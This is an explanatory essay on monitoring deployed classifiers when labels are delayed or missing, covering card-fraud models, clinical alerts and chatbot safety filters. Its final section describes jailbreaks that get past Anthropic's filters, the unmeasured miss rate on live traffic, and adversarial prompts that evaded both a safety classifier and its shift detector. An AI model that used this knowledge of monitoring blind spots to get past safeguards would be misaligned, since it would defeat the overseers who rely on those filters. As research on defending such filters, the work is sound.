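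Fraud can change a great deal in that time. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an existing fraud model at eBay, measured at the threshold where it caught 80 percent of fraud by value. Its precision, also by value, fell from 61 percent in April 2026 to 19 percent in May. With a 60-day wait, an operator would not have had complete figures for May until the end of July.

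*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) studied nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Most weeks had between 38 and 103 frauds, but the eighth had 235, of which 206 belonged to one coordinated attack. In the experiment, labels became available after two weeks, so no model could learn from the attack before the data ended. A conventional classifier that the researchers kept retraining caught only 9 percentage points more of the attack than one they never retrained. A language model that compared each payment with the user's recent history caught 38 points more.

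An operator can get an earlier estimate by scaling up the disputes received so far. If a quarter of past frauds led to a dispute within two weeks, an operator with 100 disputes after two weeks would estimate about 400 frauds. This works only if cardholders notice new frauds as quickly as old ones, and they may well take longer to notice a thief who keeps the amounts small.

### Stripe's present system

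Manapat's talks describe Stripe's practice in the 2010s. Stripe's more recent *Optimizing payments at scale* describes a wider set of options than allowing or blocking a payment. Stripe can now also ask for a CAPTCHA or an identity check with the cardholder's bank, and it picks the option with the highest expected profit. It calls this a contextual bandit problem, which means choosing between actions while learning from the results of earlier choices. Such methods usually try some options that don't look best, but they can do this without releasing likely frauds at random.

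Stripe says it now blocks fewer than 0.05 percent of legitimate transactions. In 2023, Stripe's *How we built it* gave the figure as 0.1 percent. Stripe can't calculate either figure from chargebacks alone, because blocked payments have none. ByteByteGo, working from Stripe's public statements, reports that the company has developed proprietary techniques to estimate what would have happened to blocked payments. It is unclear from this description whether random release is still one of them.

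Because fraud is rare, percentages this small can still mean that a large share of blocks are mistakes. Stripe's 2023 article put fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments. If that refers to attempted payments, half of all blocks would be mistakes at the 0.1 percent rate and a third at 0.05 percent, even if the system caught every fraud.

Some of Stripe's newer measures hide further outcomes. If a completed payment starts to look suspicious, for example because the same card turns up in an attack elsewhere, Stripe can refund it before the cardholder disputes it. This prevents a loss but also removes the dispute that would have labelled the payment as fraud, much as early treatment hides cases of septic shock. Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template* advises buyers to ask for false positive rates from production, not projections. It would also help them to ask how the vendor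 found out which blocked payments were legitimate.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

Some companies infer the missing labels instead of releasing payments. Qu and colleagues had 2.06 million labelled payments from February 2026 and 3.91 million that eBay had blocked. They had a language model write a rule for training a fraud-blocking program on both groups. For the blocked payments, the rule relied on the newest fraud model's score and the type of buyer. The resulting program was about 3 points more precise on later data than one trained on labelled payments alone. But the test relied on chargebacks, which blocked payments don't have, so it can't show that the rule was right about those payments. Qu and colleagues caution against treating the rule's output as true labels.

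A harder problem arises when labels are selective and the population changes as well. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose a way to estimate a model's error in a new population that has no labels at all, using an old population in which only some cases have them. They make four assumptions:

1. Among old cases with the same recorded features, whether a case has a label is unrelated to its outcome.
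2. The same features carry the same chance of each outcome in both populations (covariate shift).
3. Every kind of case in the old population had some chance of getting a label.
4. No kind of case is vastly more common in the new population than in the old one.

The error in the new population is then the average, over the old population, of

(p_new(x) / p_old(x)) × (D / π(x)) × L

Here L is the model's error on a case, D is 1 if the case has a label and 0 if not, π(x) is the chance that a case with features x gets a label, and the first fraction is how common such cases are in the new population relative to the old one. If a kind of case makes up 10 percent of the old population and 30 percent of the new one, and half of the old cases of that kind have labels, each labelled one counts 3 × 2 = 6 times. Manapat's weighting is the special case in which the population stays the same and the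 operator sets π.

Usually nobody knows these chances and ratios exactly, and errors in them can badly distort the result. Ulichney and Coston also train a model to predict L from the features. They average its predictions over the new population, then use the weighted labelled cases to correct for its mistakes. This combination is known as double machine learning. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two parts' errors, so it is small if both parts are reasonably accurate.

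The researchers tested the method on intensive-care records, using a model trained at one US hospital and applied to three others whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. They used real patient features but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error. In the simulation, older patients were both sicker and less likely to have a label. The method had the least bias at all three hospitals, while methods that corrected only for the difference in patients or only for the missing labels could be far from the true error. But at one hospital, the results were too uncertain to show which method had the smallest typical error.

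A second experiment used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For a marker of heart trouble, the paper's method estimated a significantly higher error at two of the hospitals than a method that ignored the shift. The choice of method therefore matters, but we can't tell which estimate was right because the true error is unknown.

The first two assumptions can't be checked from the data. When Ulichney and Coston broke either one in simulations, every method became more biased as the violation grew. If doctors act on signs that nobody recorded, the first assumption can fail, as can Feng and colleagues' assumption about untreated patients.

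For card fraud with a fixed threshold, the third assumption fails. A payment above the threshold has no chance of getting a label, so π is zero and no weight can correct for it. Releasing some of these payments at random fixes this. It also makes the first assumption true, because only the score and chance determine which risky payments go through. Random release can't guarantee the second assumption. If Stripe expanded into a country where thieves behaved differently, weighted outcomes from its existing markets would give the wrong estimate, and Stripe would need to release some payments in the new country.

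### Where nobody should release at random

The case for random release is fairly strong for card payments. The amount of the payment roughly limits the loss, a refund can usually repay the cardholder, and without any releases Stripe would not discover the 2,000 good customers in the example. But whoever learns from the experiment should also pay for it. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* says that businesses are ultimately responsible for the payments they accept, including fraudulent ones. Unless Stripe compensates them or they have agreed to take part, a deliberate release uses their money to test Stripe's classifier.

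Loans are different because the borrower may be the one who suffers. A borrower who can't repay may lose a home, and the lender may wait years for the label. It would be wrong to approve applicants whom the lender expects to default in order to count how many do, even if the lender absorbed its own losses. But a lender that never approves them won't learn which of them would have repaid. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) discusses a compromise for payments, exploring mainly where the expected cost is low or the model is uncertain. A lender could similarly offer small, affordable loans to some applicants just below the cut-off. It would learn little about applicants far below the cut-off, or about how the same people would cope with a larger loan.

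Operators should never let dangerous content through for the sake of measurement, and they rarely need to. Reviewers can tell from a message itself whether it contains instructions for making a weapon, without knowing what happens after someone reads it. They can therefore label a random sample of blocked messages, as they can with images that Pinterest has removed.

Human review of blocked payments can provide nearly the same information as releasing them. Staff could ask a random sample of cardholders whether they had tried to make the purchase, while the payment stayed blocked. Some wouldn't reply, and some contact details would belong to the thief, but the answers would reveal many false positives without losing any goods. Qu and colleagues also call for human review and a way for wrongly blocked buyers to seek redress.

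Human review is more limited for rejected loans. A reviewer can find errors in the file, such as another person's debts or a mistyped income, and these are worth correcting whether or not the applicant would have repaid. But the reviewer can only give an opinion on whether the applicant would have repaid, and a reviewer who reads the same file as the classifier may make the same mistake. A lender can test its reviewers by mixing in old approved loans with the outcomes hidden. Good results would be encouraging, but they might not apply to rejected applicants, because the lender had already judged the applicants in the test to be safe.

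## Tests that decide when to label more and when to raise an alarm

An operator who collects labels from reviewers or chargebacks has to decide each week whether the latest figures are bad enough to act on. An ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. Over 20 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

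Pooling all the labels since launch makes the weekly tests overlap, which lowers the figure to about 25 percent after 20 tests. But it keeps rising as long as the operator keeps testing. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed the effect on simulated data. They calculated an ordinary lower bound on an average, designed to be wrong 10 percent of the time, and recalculated it as new data arrived. The share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon passed 10 percent.

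An operator who plans 20 tests can run each at the 0.25 percent level, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5 percent. If monitoring has no planned end, the levels have to shrink from week to week so that their sum never exceeds 5 percent. Under one schedule that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the test in week 20 would run at 0.0076 percent and detect only very large changes.

### A bound that holds at every look

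Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid the problem with a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. Their test gives each output a loss between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, so the average loss, called the risk, is the error rate. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, the largest rise in risk that doesn't warrant an alarm.

Before launch, the operator uses n labelled examples from the old population to calculate an upper bound on the old risk:

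U = R̂₀ + w₀

R̂₀ is the average loss on those examples, and the margin w₀ is wide enough that U is too low with a probability of at most δ₀. After launch, the operator updates a lower bound on the new risk as labels arrive:

Lₜ = R̂ₜ − wₜ

R̂ₜ is the average loss over all t labels so far. The margin wₜ is wide enough that the probability of Lₜ ever exceeding the true average risk, at any t, is at most δ₁. The alarm sounds when

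Lₜ > U + ε

If the true average risk never exceeds the old risk plus ε, a false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ₀ + δ₁, however often the operator checks.

The simplest formula for the first margin is Hoeffding's, w₀ = √(ln(1/δ₀)/(2n)). With 1,000 old labels and δ₀ at 2.5 percent, it gives 4.3 percentage points, which is more than the entire error rate of a spam filter that is wrong 3 percent of the time. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that narrow when the losses vary little. In their main simulation, 1,000 labels gave a margin of about 2.5 points for a classifier with an error rate of roughly 13 percent.

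That simulation used label shift, with 25 percent positives in the old population and a tolerance of 5 points. The researchers varied the new share of positives from 10 to 90 percent. By the paper's formulas, the shift becomes harmful at about 44 percent positives, and below 25 percent it lowers the error rate. The tests with narrower bounds detected more of the harmful shifts and needed fewer labels. In another run, the share of positives rose by 10 points after every 200 examples, and the test still consistently detected the harm.

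The researchers also tested a digit classifier on distorted images, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred some digits, drew zigzags over others and moved others sideways. Only the moved digits consistently set off the alarm, although people would probably find them the easiest to read. An input-drift test could have reacted to all three distortions without showing which one mattered.

The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, even if the population keeps changing. But it assumes that the data points are independent, which fails if one thief tries the same card ten times. Labels may arrive late or in batches, but this delays the alarm. They must also be correct and represent the outputs the operator cares about. If chargebacks were the only labels, the test would track missed fraud but not honest customers' payments that the classifier blocked. Weighted samples can make the margins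 much wider because the loss must have a known maximum, and weighting raises it. If a released payment counts as 200, its loss can be as high as 200.

### Tolerance, labels and delay

The running margin largely determines how long a harmful shift can last before the alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, analyse a simple version of it:

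wₜ = (ln(1/δ₁) + ψ(λ)Vₜ) / (λt)

Vₜ is the sum of the squared differences between each loss and the average of the earlier ones, λ is a tuning constant between 0 and 1, and ψ(λ) is −ln(1 − λ) − λ. Suppose the error rate has been p since monitoring began, and p is higher than the alarm limit U + ε by an amount Δ. Vₜ is then about t × p(1 − p), and the number of labels needed for an alarm is roughly

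ln(1/δ₁) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)p(1 − p))

One example is a spam filter with an old error rate of 3 percent, an upper bound U of 4 percent, and a δ₁ of 2.5 percent. The table uses the best λ for each case, so an operator who doesn't know p in advance would need somewhat more labels.

| Tolerance | Alarm limit | Labels if errors rise to 8% | Labels if errors rise to 12% | Weeks for 12%, at 100 labels a week | Weeks for 12%, at 400 labels a week |
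|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 760 | 230 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 points | 6% | 1,600 | 300 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 points | 8% | No alarm expected | 610 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 points | 10% | No alarm expected | 2,200 | 22 | 5.5 |

With a wider tolerance, the test does not flag smaller shifts and takes longer to flag large ones. If errors rise to 12 percent, widening the tolerance from 2 points to 6 makes the delay about seven times as long.

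Labelling fewer messages each week delays the alarm, so the filter makes more mistakes before anyone is alerted. At 100,000 messages a week, a rise in the error rate from 3 to 12 percent adds 9,000 mistakes a week. With a tolerance of 4 points, the filter would make about 55,000 extra mistakes before the alarm if reviewers labelled 100 messages a week, and about 14,000 if they labelled 400.

Reducing the risk of false alarms takes relatively few extra labels. Cutting δ₁ from 2.5 to 0.25 percent increases the number of labels needed by 62 percent. A better test before launch also reduces the number needed later. If the operator had enough old labels to know that the old error rate was exactly 3 percent, an alarm with a 4-point tolerance would take about 410 labels instead of 610.

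These delays apply only if the shift is present when monitoring starts. The test averages over the whole period, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If the filter makes 3 percent errors for a year and then jumps to 12 percent, the true average doesn't pass a 5 percent limit for another 15 weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test raises one. The chance of a false alarm then grows with time, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the false-alarm limit of each test. With weekly steps and a 1 percent limit, that is at least 100 weeks.

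Other methods track the current risk instead of the average. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats monitoring as a series of imaginary bets against the claim that the risk is acceptable. If the claim is true, the bettor's money has at most a 5 percent chance of ever growing 20-fold, so an alarm triggered at that point has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

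Unlabelled data can shorten the delay a little. Zhang and colleagues have a second model label the unlabelled inputs, calculate the deployed model's average loss against those labels, and then use a few true labels to correct the result. At each step, the estimate is

η × (average loss on unlabelled inputs, by the second model's labels) + average of (true loss − η × loss by the second model's labels) on labelled inputs

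The constant η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. That model's mistakes cancel out on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. With one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, the method raised an alarm about 160 steps after noisy images had pushed the risk past the limit, compared with about 200 steps for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. For a language model answering questions, the delays were about 220 and 250 steps respectively. A label-free version of the test, from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), raised no alarm in the image experiment.

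The correction needs true labels for current inputs, for the same reason Pinterest checks live traffic as well as its golden set. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends the same combination to hospitals that use an AI judge to check another AI system.

### MLDemon's changing label schedule

MLDemon, the monitoring method of Ginart and colleagues, controls when labels are collected, whereas the tests above take the supply of labels as given. Experts first label a batch of consecutive inputs (35 in the experiments). MLDemon uses these labels to estimate the classifier's accuracy, then pauses labelling. After each new batch, it pairs the change in estimated accuracy with the change in an anomaly signal, such as the classifier's average confidence, and fits a straight line to all the pairs so far.

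During a pause, MLDemon calculates how likely its last accuracy estimate is to still be close enough. It combines a calculation based on the age of the labels and an assumed limit on the speed of drift with another that uses the fitted line to predict the change in accuracy from the anomaly signal. If the combined likelihood is high enough, it extends the pause. If the line has predicted past changes badly, the signal has little influence, and MLDemon collects labels at regular intervals. When the operator only wants to know whether accuracy is above some minimum, MLDemon can also wait longer while accuracy is far from that minimum.

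Ginart and colleagues compared MLDemon with two simpler policies: periodic labelling, which requests a batch of labels at fixed intervals, and an anomaly policy, which requests labels only when the anomaly signal crosses a threshold. They used 7,300 emails from one inbox, 45,000 rain forecasts for Australia, and 40,000 face images in which more and more people wore masks. To reach the same average error in its accuracy estimates, MLDemon needed up to 40 percent fewer labels than periodic labelling and in some cases about a third fewer than the anomaly policy. It saved no labels on the weather data, where the signal predicted accuracy too poorly to justify longer pauses between requests.

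On the face images, the anomaly policy missed the gradual early decline in accuracy and triggered labelling only near the end, when the number of masks rose sharply. Such a failure goes unnoticed because the policy's last accuracy estimate stays on the dashboard until the next batch of labels. If the meaning of the inputs changes but their appearance doesn't, that estimate can stay there indefinitely.

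Ginart and colleagues also prove this as a worst-case result. They add the cost of labels to the error in the accuracy estimates and work out how large the total can get when the population drifts slowly. For periodic labelling and MLDemon, the total shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the drift speed, so drift that is 16 times slower roughly halves it. No policy can do much better in the worst case. The anomaly policy's worst-case total doesn't shrink, however slow the drift and whichever detector the operator uses.

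Drift also increases the labelling needed to make an estimate more precise. Halving the error takes four times as many labels when the population is fixed. When the population drifts, each batch also becomes out of date twice as soon by the stricter standard, so the labelling rate must be roughly eight times as high.

Ginart and colleagues assume that expert labels arrive instantly and contain no errors, so MLDemon's savings in practice depend on fast, accurate experts. If an operator sets the initial trust in the anomaly signal too high, MLDemon can stop asking for labels altogether after a certain point, which the researchers call dangerous.

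### Labels for choosing a repair

After an alarm, it is still unclear whether a proposed repair would help. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (October 2026) uses labels to decide this one batch of inputs at a time. Its method, PORTAL, compares the unchanged model with several altered versions. One version recalculates the network's internal scaling from the incoming images, another averages the predictions for each image and its mirror image, and a third does both.

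All versions make predictions before anyone labels the batch, so a single label scores every version on the same input. Inputs on which all versions agree don't help to choose between them. PORTAL groups the remaining inputs by their pattern of predictions and selects inputs for labelling where labels are most likely to improve the choice. It stops when the labels left in the budget couldn't put another version ahead, or when the possible gain in accuracy is smaller than the cost of a label. The chosen version then classifies a separate part of the batch.

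The researchers trained a model on photos and applied it to paintings, cartoons and sketches. The version with both alterations worked well when the images arrived in mixed order. When they arrived grouped by category, its accuracy fell to 22.6 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for the unchanged model and 51.3 percent for PORTAL. On a set of corrupted images where the same version was consistently good, PORTAL was slightly less accurate than using that version throughout, at 79.3 against 79.7 percent. PORTAL needed about 610 labels, while a method that used a fixed number of labels on every batch needed 7,065 for similar accuracy.

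Comparing two good versions can take far more labels than this. In one experiment, 75 randomly chosen labels still left a 24 to 39 percent chance of picking the worse one. If the labelled inputs are unrepresentative enough to favour the worse version, more labels make the wrong choice more likely.

Old labels can also mislead. In a simulation, the researchers abruptly changed which labels went with each pattern of predictions. The old labels favoured the previous choice so heavily that PORTAL could not have reversed it with the number of new labels it was allowed to collect, so it collected none. Its accuracy fell from 72 to 23 percent. A variant that gradually discounted old labels recovered to 68 percent. Another variant, which collected periodic check labels, used up to 120 labels and found the best version again within ten batches in 92 percent of runs after an abrupt change and 80 percent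 after a gradual one. With up to 160 labels, it did so in 94 percent of runs after a gradual change.

PORTAL's labels can't replace a random audit, because they come mainly from inputs on which the versions disagree. They show which version is best, but that version could still be wrong on half of the images. The researchers also train later versions on these labels, which in one test raised accuracy from 60 to 73 percent. That test used 393 labels, only about 71 of them to choose between versions.

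### Should hospitals have to test?

Dolin and colleagues argue that statistically valid monitoring should be standard for AI that makes diagnoses or predictions in digital health. They say clinicians now mostly check such tools by hand and at irregular intervals, and may notice a decline only after patients have been harmed. A formal test has a stated error rate, and others can reproduce it. Dolin and colleagues prefer such tests to models that keep updating themselves, which need frequent labels, are hard to audit and can lose accuracy unnoticed.

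Their proposal starts with tests for a change in the data, including the relation between inputs and labels. If these find a change, the hospital tests whether performance M has fallen by more than a tolerance τ:

M_before − M_after > τ

It can also test whether M_after is below a required minimum. If performance has fallen, the hospital looks for the group of patients with the largest drop and collects more labels from that group. This order saves labels, but a hospital that skipped the tests that need labels and checked only the inputs would repeat the anomaly policy's mistake.

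The evidence for neglect is that reportedly 9 percent of registered tools have a surveillance plan. Dolin and colleagues take this figure from a review of reporting gaps that Muralidharan and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes the review as covering 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023, based on the summaries that manufacturers must give the US Food and Drug Administration. The 9 percent therefore seems to be the share of devices whose summaries mention a plan. Other manufacturers may have plans that they left out, and a plan in a summary doesn't prove that anyone carries it out. The figure is good evidence of poor disclosure but weaker evidence of what hospitals and manufacturers do.

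The most serious objection to the proposal is that the labels may be biased. A false-alarm guarantee covers only errors due to chance, not the bias that Feng and colleagues tried to avoid, which makes a sepsis alert look less accurate when it prevents sepsis. With enough patients, a valid test would confirm the apparent decline, and the hospital might switch off an alert that was saving lives. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adds that monitoring should aim to limit patients' exposure to a faulty model as well as to estimate changes in its performance. A slow test can expose many patients to a faulty model even if it raises few false alarms.

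Slow tests would be a particular problem for small hospitals. In the spam filter example, detecting a rise in errors from 3 to 8 percent took about 1,600 labels with a 2-point tolerance. A hospital that reviewed 20 charts a week would need about 80 weeks to collect that many, and until then its records would show a series of tests without an alarm. Dolin and colleagues call their test useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but it starts by assuming that performance is acceptable and looks for evidence against it, so the absence of an alarm may only mean that there are too few labels. To demonstrate acceptable performance, the hospital would have to show that an upper bound on the current error rate is below its limit, and the tool would fail that test if there were too few labels.

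Testing many groups of patients raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeated testing over time does. Testing 20 separate groups once each carries the same 64 percent chance of a false alarm as 20 weekly tests. Dolin and colleagues cite methods that limit false alarms across many tests, but these don't supply the missing labels. A group that makes up 5 percent of patients will make up only about 5 percent of a random sample, so detecting a given decline in that group takes about 20 times as many labels overall as detecting the same decline across all patients. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital has to trade off false alarms, delay, label budget and detail about groups, and they ask it to state its priorities openly.

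Other critics consider statistical tests too narrow. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) argues that monitoring rarely explains why a particular failure happened or what to correct. It proposes reviews modelled on surgeons' morbidity and mortality conferences, in which staff reconstruct individual cases without assigning blame. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* warns that focusing on an algorithm's performance can play down the people who use it, and cites a study of how an eye-disease classifier affected nurses' decisions and patients in Thai clinics. These are good reasons to do more than test, but case reviews can't replace tests because they don't show whether failures are becoming more common.

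A uniform standard could also be hard to apply because some hospitals have much better infrastructure than others, a concern raised in discussions reported in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025). Most participants agreed that the type of surveillance should depend on the model and its risk of distribution shift, and they discussed monthly audit reports for high-risk systems. Dolin and colleagues' approach allows for this, since each hospital would set its own tolerance based on what it considers a clinically meaningful drop. A hospital with few reviewers might choose a wide tolerance because it is easier to meet, so it should first set the tolerance by the harm to patients and then work out how many labels it needs.

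## Safety classifiers on chatbot traffic

Chatbot companies use classifiers to check what users write and what the chatbot replies, and to block exchanges that look dangerous. The misuse they are meant to stop, such as requests for help with building a biological weapon, is so rare that human reviewers might never come across it. By contrast, a hospital that reviews only 20 charts a week will still come across sepsis now and then. Even one miss by a classifier may be too many, because a biological weapon could kill thousands of people.

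### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described its defences in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Classifiers check conversations as they happen and block information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations for signs that someone got around these real-time filters. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, which are ways around the filters, and exempts some customers it has vetted.

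*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version with two stages. The first stage checks every exchange with a classifier that needs very little compute because it reuses calculations the chatbot has already made. Exchanges it flags go to a second stage, which is more accurate but uses more compute, and only the second stage can block them. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without frustrating users, as Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains. In an earlier two-stage design, about 10 percent of traffic reached the second stage.

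The company trains these classifiers on synthetic conversations based on a written list of rules, so training doesn't depend on labels from live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tested the new system on live traffic in a silent trial, like the one a hospital can run before it launches an alert. The new system flagged 0.05 percent of the traffic, whereas the first version had refused 0.38 percent.

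### Why the traffic changes

A filter's error rate depends heavily on who is asking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the filter wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of the questions in one chemistry test and 26.05 percent in a harder one. If a university gave its chemists access to the chatbot, wrongful blocks could rise sharply even if the filter and its rules stayed the same.

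A new model can change what a classifier should block. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, so at launch the classifier caught almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut these switches by about 85 percent in its tests. The company's rule change caused concept drift, because a question about a lab result could fall under the rules at launch and outside them in August. Anyone who had labelled traffic under the old rules would have to label it again. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but gives no miss rate for either version.

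Long conversations are also difficult because a reply can look harmless without the messages before it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced separate checks on prompts and replies with a classifier that receives both together. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company also tests new models on long conversations before release. Other models grade the replies, and people review some of the results.

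The hardest shift to handle comes from people who study the filter and adapt to it. In a public challenge against earlier Anthropic classifiers, 339 people got past the filter on the first of eight questions. Only four got answers to all eight, taking 50 hours on average. Getting the last answer took at least three more hours after the first seven. Anthropic nevertheless expected attackers to develop techniques suited to such filters over time.

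When Anthropic learns of a new attack technique, it has language models write variations of it and retrains the classifier on them. This takes 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two of testing and sometimes days to deploy. The company tried the approach on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks. Training on the first half cut the success rate of the second half from 11 to 0.53 percent, but it also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

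A repair like this can begin only after someone has reported the technique. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, concludes that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If outsiders find techniques that the company's own searches miss, attackers may find some too.

### One dangerous request in 100,000

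Nobody knows how rare dangerous requests are, but if one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none. Reviewers would have to read 300,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Estimating the miss rate takes far more labelling. A sample would need 3 million requests to include about 30 dangerous ones. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. If the filter had missed 3 of the 30, the Wilson interval for its miss rate would still run from 3 to 26 percent.

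If about one request in 100,000 is dangerous, a filter that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless requests produces about 100 false flags for every dangerous request. Its precision is then around 1 percent, even if it catches every dangerous request. Because false flags are so common, reviewers can measure precision by reading only a few hundred flagged exchanges.

The 0.05 percent that Cunningham and colleagues report is the share of traffic flagged, not an error rate measured against labels. If only 1 in 100,000 requests is dangerous, nearly all flags are false, so the figure closely approximates the false positive rate but contains almost no information about misses. Out of 10 million requests, 100 would be dangerous, and the filter would wrongly flag about 5,000 others. If it caught 90 of the dangerous ones, there would be about 5,090 flags. If a new jailbreak spread and it caught only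 10, there would be about 5,010, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

Sampling risky items more heavily, as Pinterest does, helps only if the missed requests still get fairly high risk scores, and a successful jailbreak may well get a low one. Reducing the number of false flags can also discard real cases. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI for misbehaviour by the models, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. A second filter keeps the number that low by cutting false positives by a factor of about 185. In two cases it also removed most of the true positives, according to thezvi.

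The best evidence on what these classifiers miss comes from deliberate attacks. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic says that the classifiers it planned to release blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 test examples. It made these by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, so the test covers many variations on a few questions but no new techniques. Cunningham and colleagues report that in over 1,700 hours of attacks on their final system, nobody found a way to get fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Experts had found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

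These tests measure how much work an attacker needs, but they don't measure the share of dangerous requests that get through. Anthropic's papers and safeguards report give no miss rate for live traffic. The safeguards report also doesn't describe any random human audit of conversations the filters let through.

### An alarm on the filter's scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a safety classifier's scores could reveal a shift without new labels. The study used two small classifiers (DeBERTa and Text-Moderation) and two large ones (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma). Each scores a prompt from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe.

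The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. For every possible score s, it calculates the share of scores at or below s in each group, and then takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

If 90 percent of the old scores are below 0.2 but only 50 percent of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.4. Leong ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. The detector needs no labels for new traffic, but someone must already have judged the reference prompts harmless.

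Leong tested 800 configurations: four classifiers, five kinds of shift and two window sizes, with 20 random repetitions of each combination. Each shifted stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted set. The shifted sets contained reworded harmful prompts, prompts in mixed language, long texts, prompts from public collections of jailbreaks, and prompts altered by an automated attack. In 694 configurations, or 86.8 percent, the alarm sounded after the shift began and did not sound on a matching stream without a shift. With the smaller window, the alarm took an average of 39.7 prompts to sound. It eventually sounded in all 800 shifted streams, so the other 106 configurations failed because of false alarms.

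This is much easier than monitoring a chatbot. The traffic changed abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so scores could rise simply because the classifier was working correctly. Leong acknowledges that the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The test on long texts is also weaker than it sounds, because the software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless material in 200 of the 300.

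Smaller changes were harder to detect. In a simulation, about 20 percent of the traffic had to shift before the detector raised an alarm 80 percent of the time. A cumulative sum like the one Feng and colleagues used for patients could detect a shift in 4 percent of the traffic after about 930 prompts, but in one of two runs on varied harmless traffic it gave false alarms every time. A 4 percent share is still 4,000 times as common as one request in 100,000.

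The detector did worst when an attack succeeded. Leong selected 22 altered prompts that had fooled DeBERTa and added them to its traffic. The detector missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs because most of these prompts now scored as low as harmless ones.

The false-alarm rate also rose, from 4.3 to 23.4 percent, when Leong added code, creative writing and longer dialogues to the harmless traffic. Recalculating the alarm threshold on the new mixture lowered the rate to 2.6 percent. But Leong had first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62 percent of the creative writing. An operator who did the same with live traffic would be relying on the filter to decide which prompts were harmless, unless people checked a sample.

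### Recalibration without new labels

Leong also tested a way to adjust the classifier's decisions after an alarm. It uses conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of plausible labels instead of always choosing one:

1. For each of 300 old labelled examples, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Find the cut-off q that about 90 percent of these values do not exceed.
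3. For a new prompt, include each label ("safe" or "unsafe") for which 1 minus its probability is at most q.
4. If the set contains exactly one label, use it. If it contains both or neither, abstain.

Coverage is the share of prompts whose correct label is in the set. It should be about 90 percent as long as the new prompts come from the old population. After an alarm, the method recalculates q, giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new prompts. The weights come from another classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones. The method needs labelled old prompts and unlabelled new ones, and it assumes covariate shift.

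The table shows coverage for the reworded harmful prompts.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

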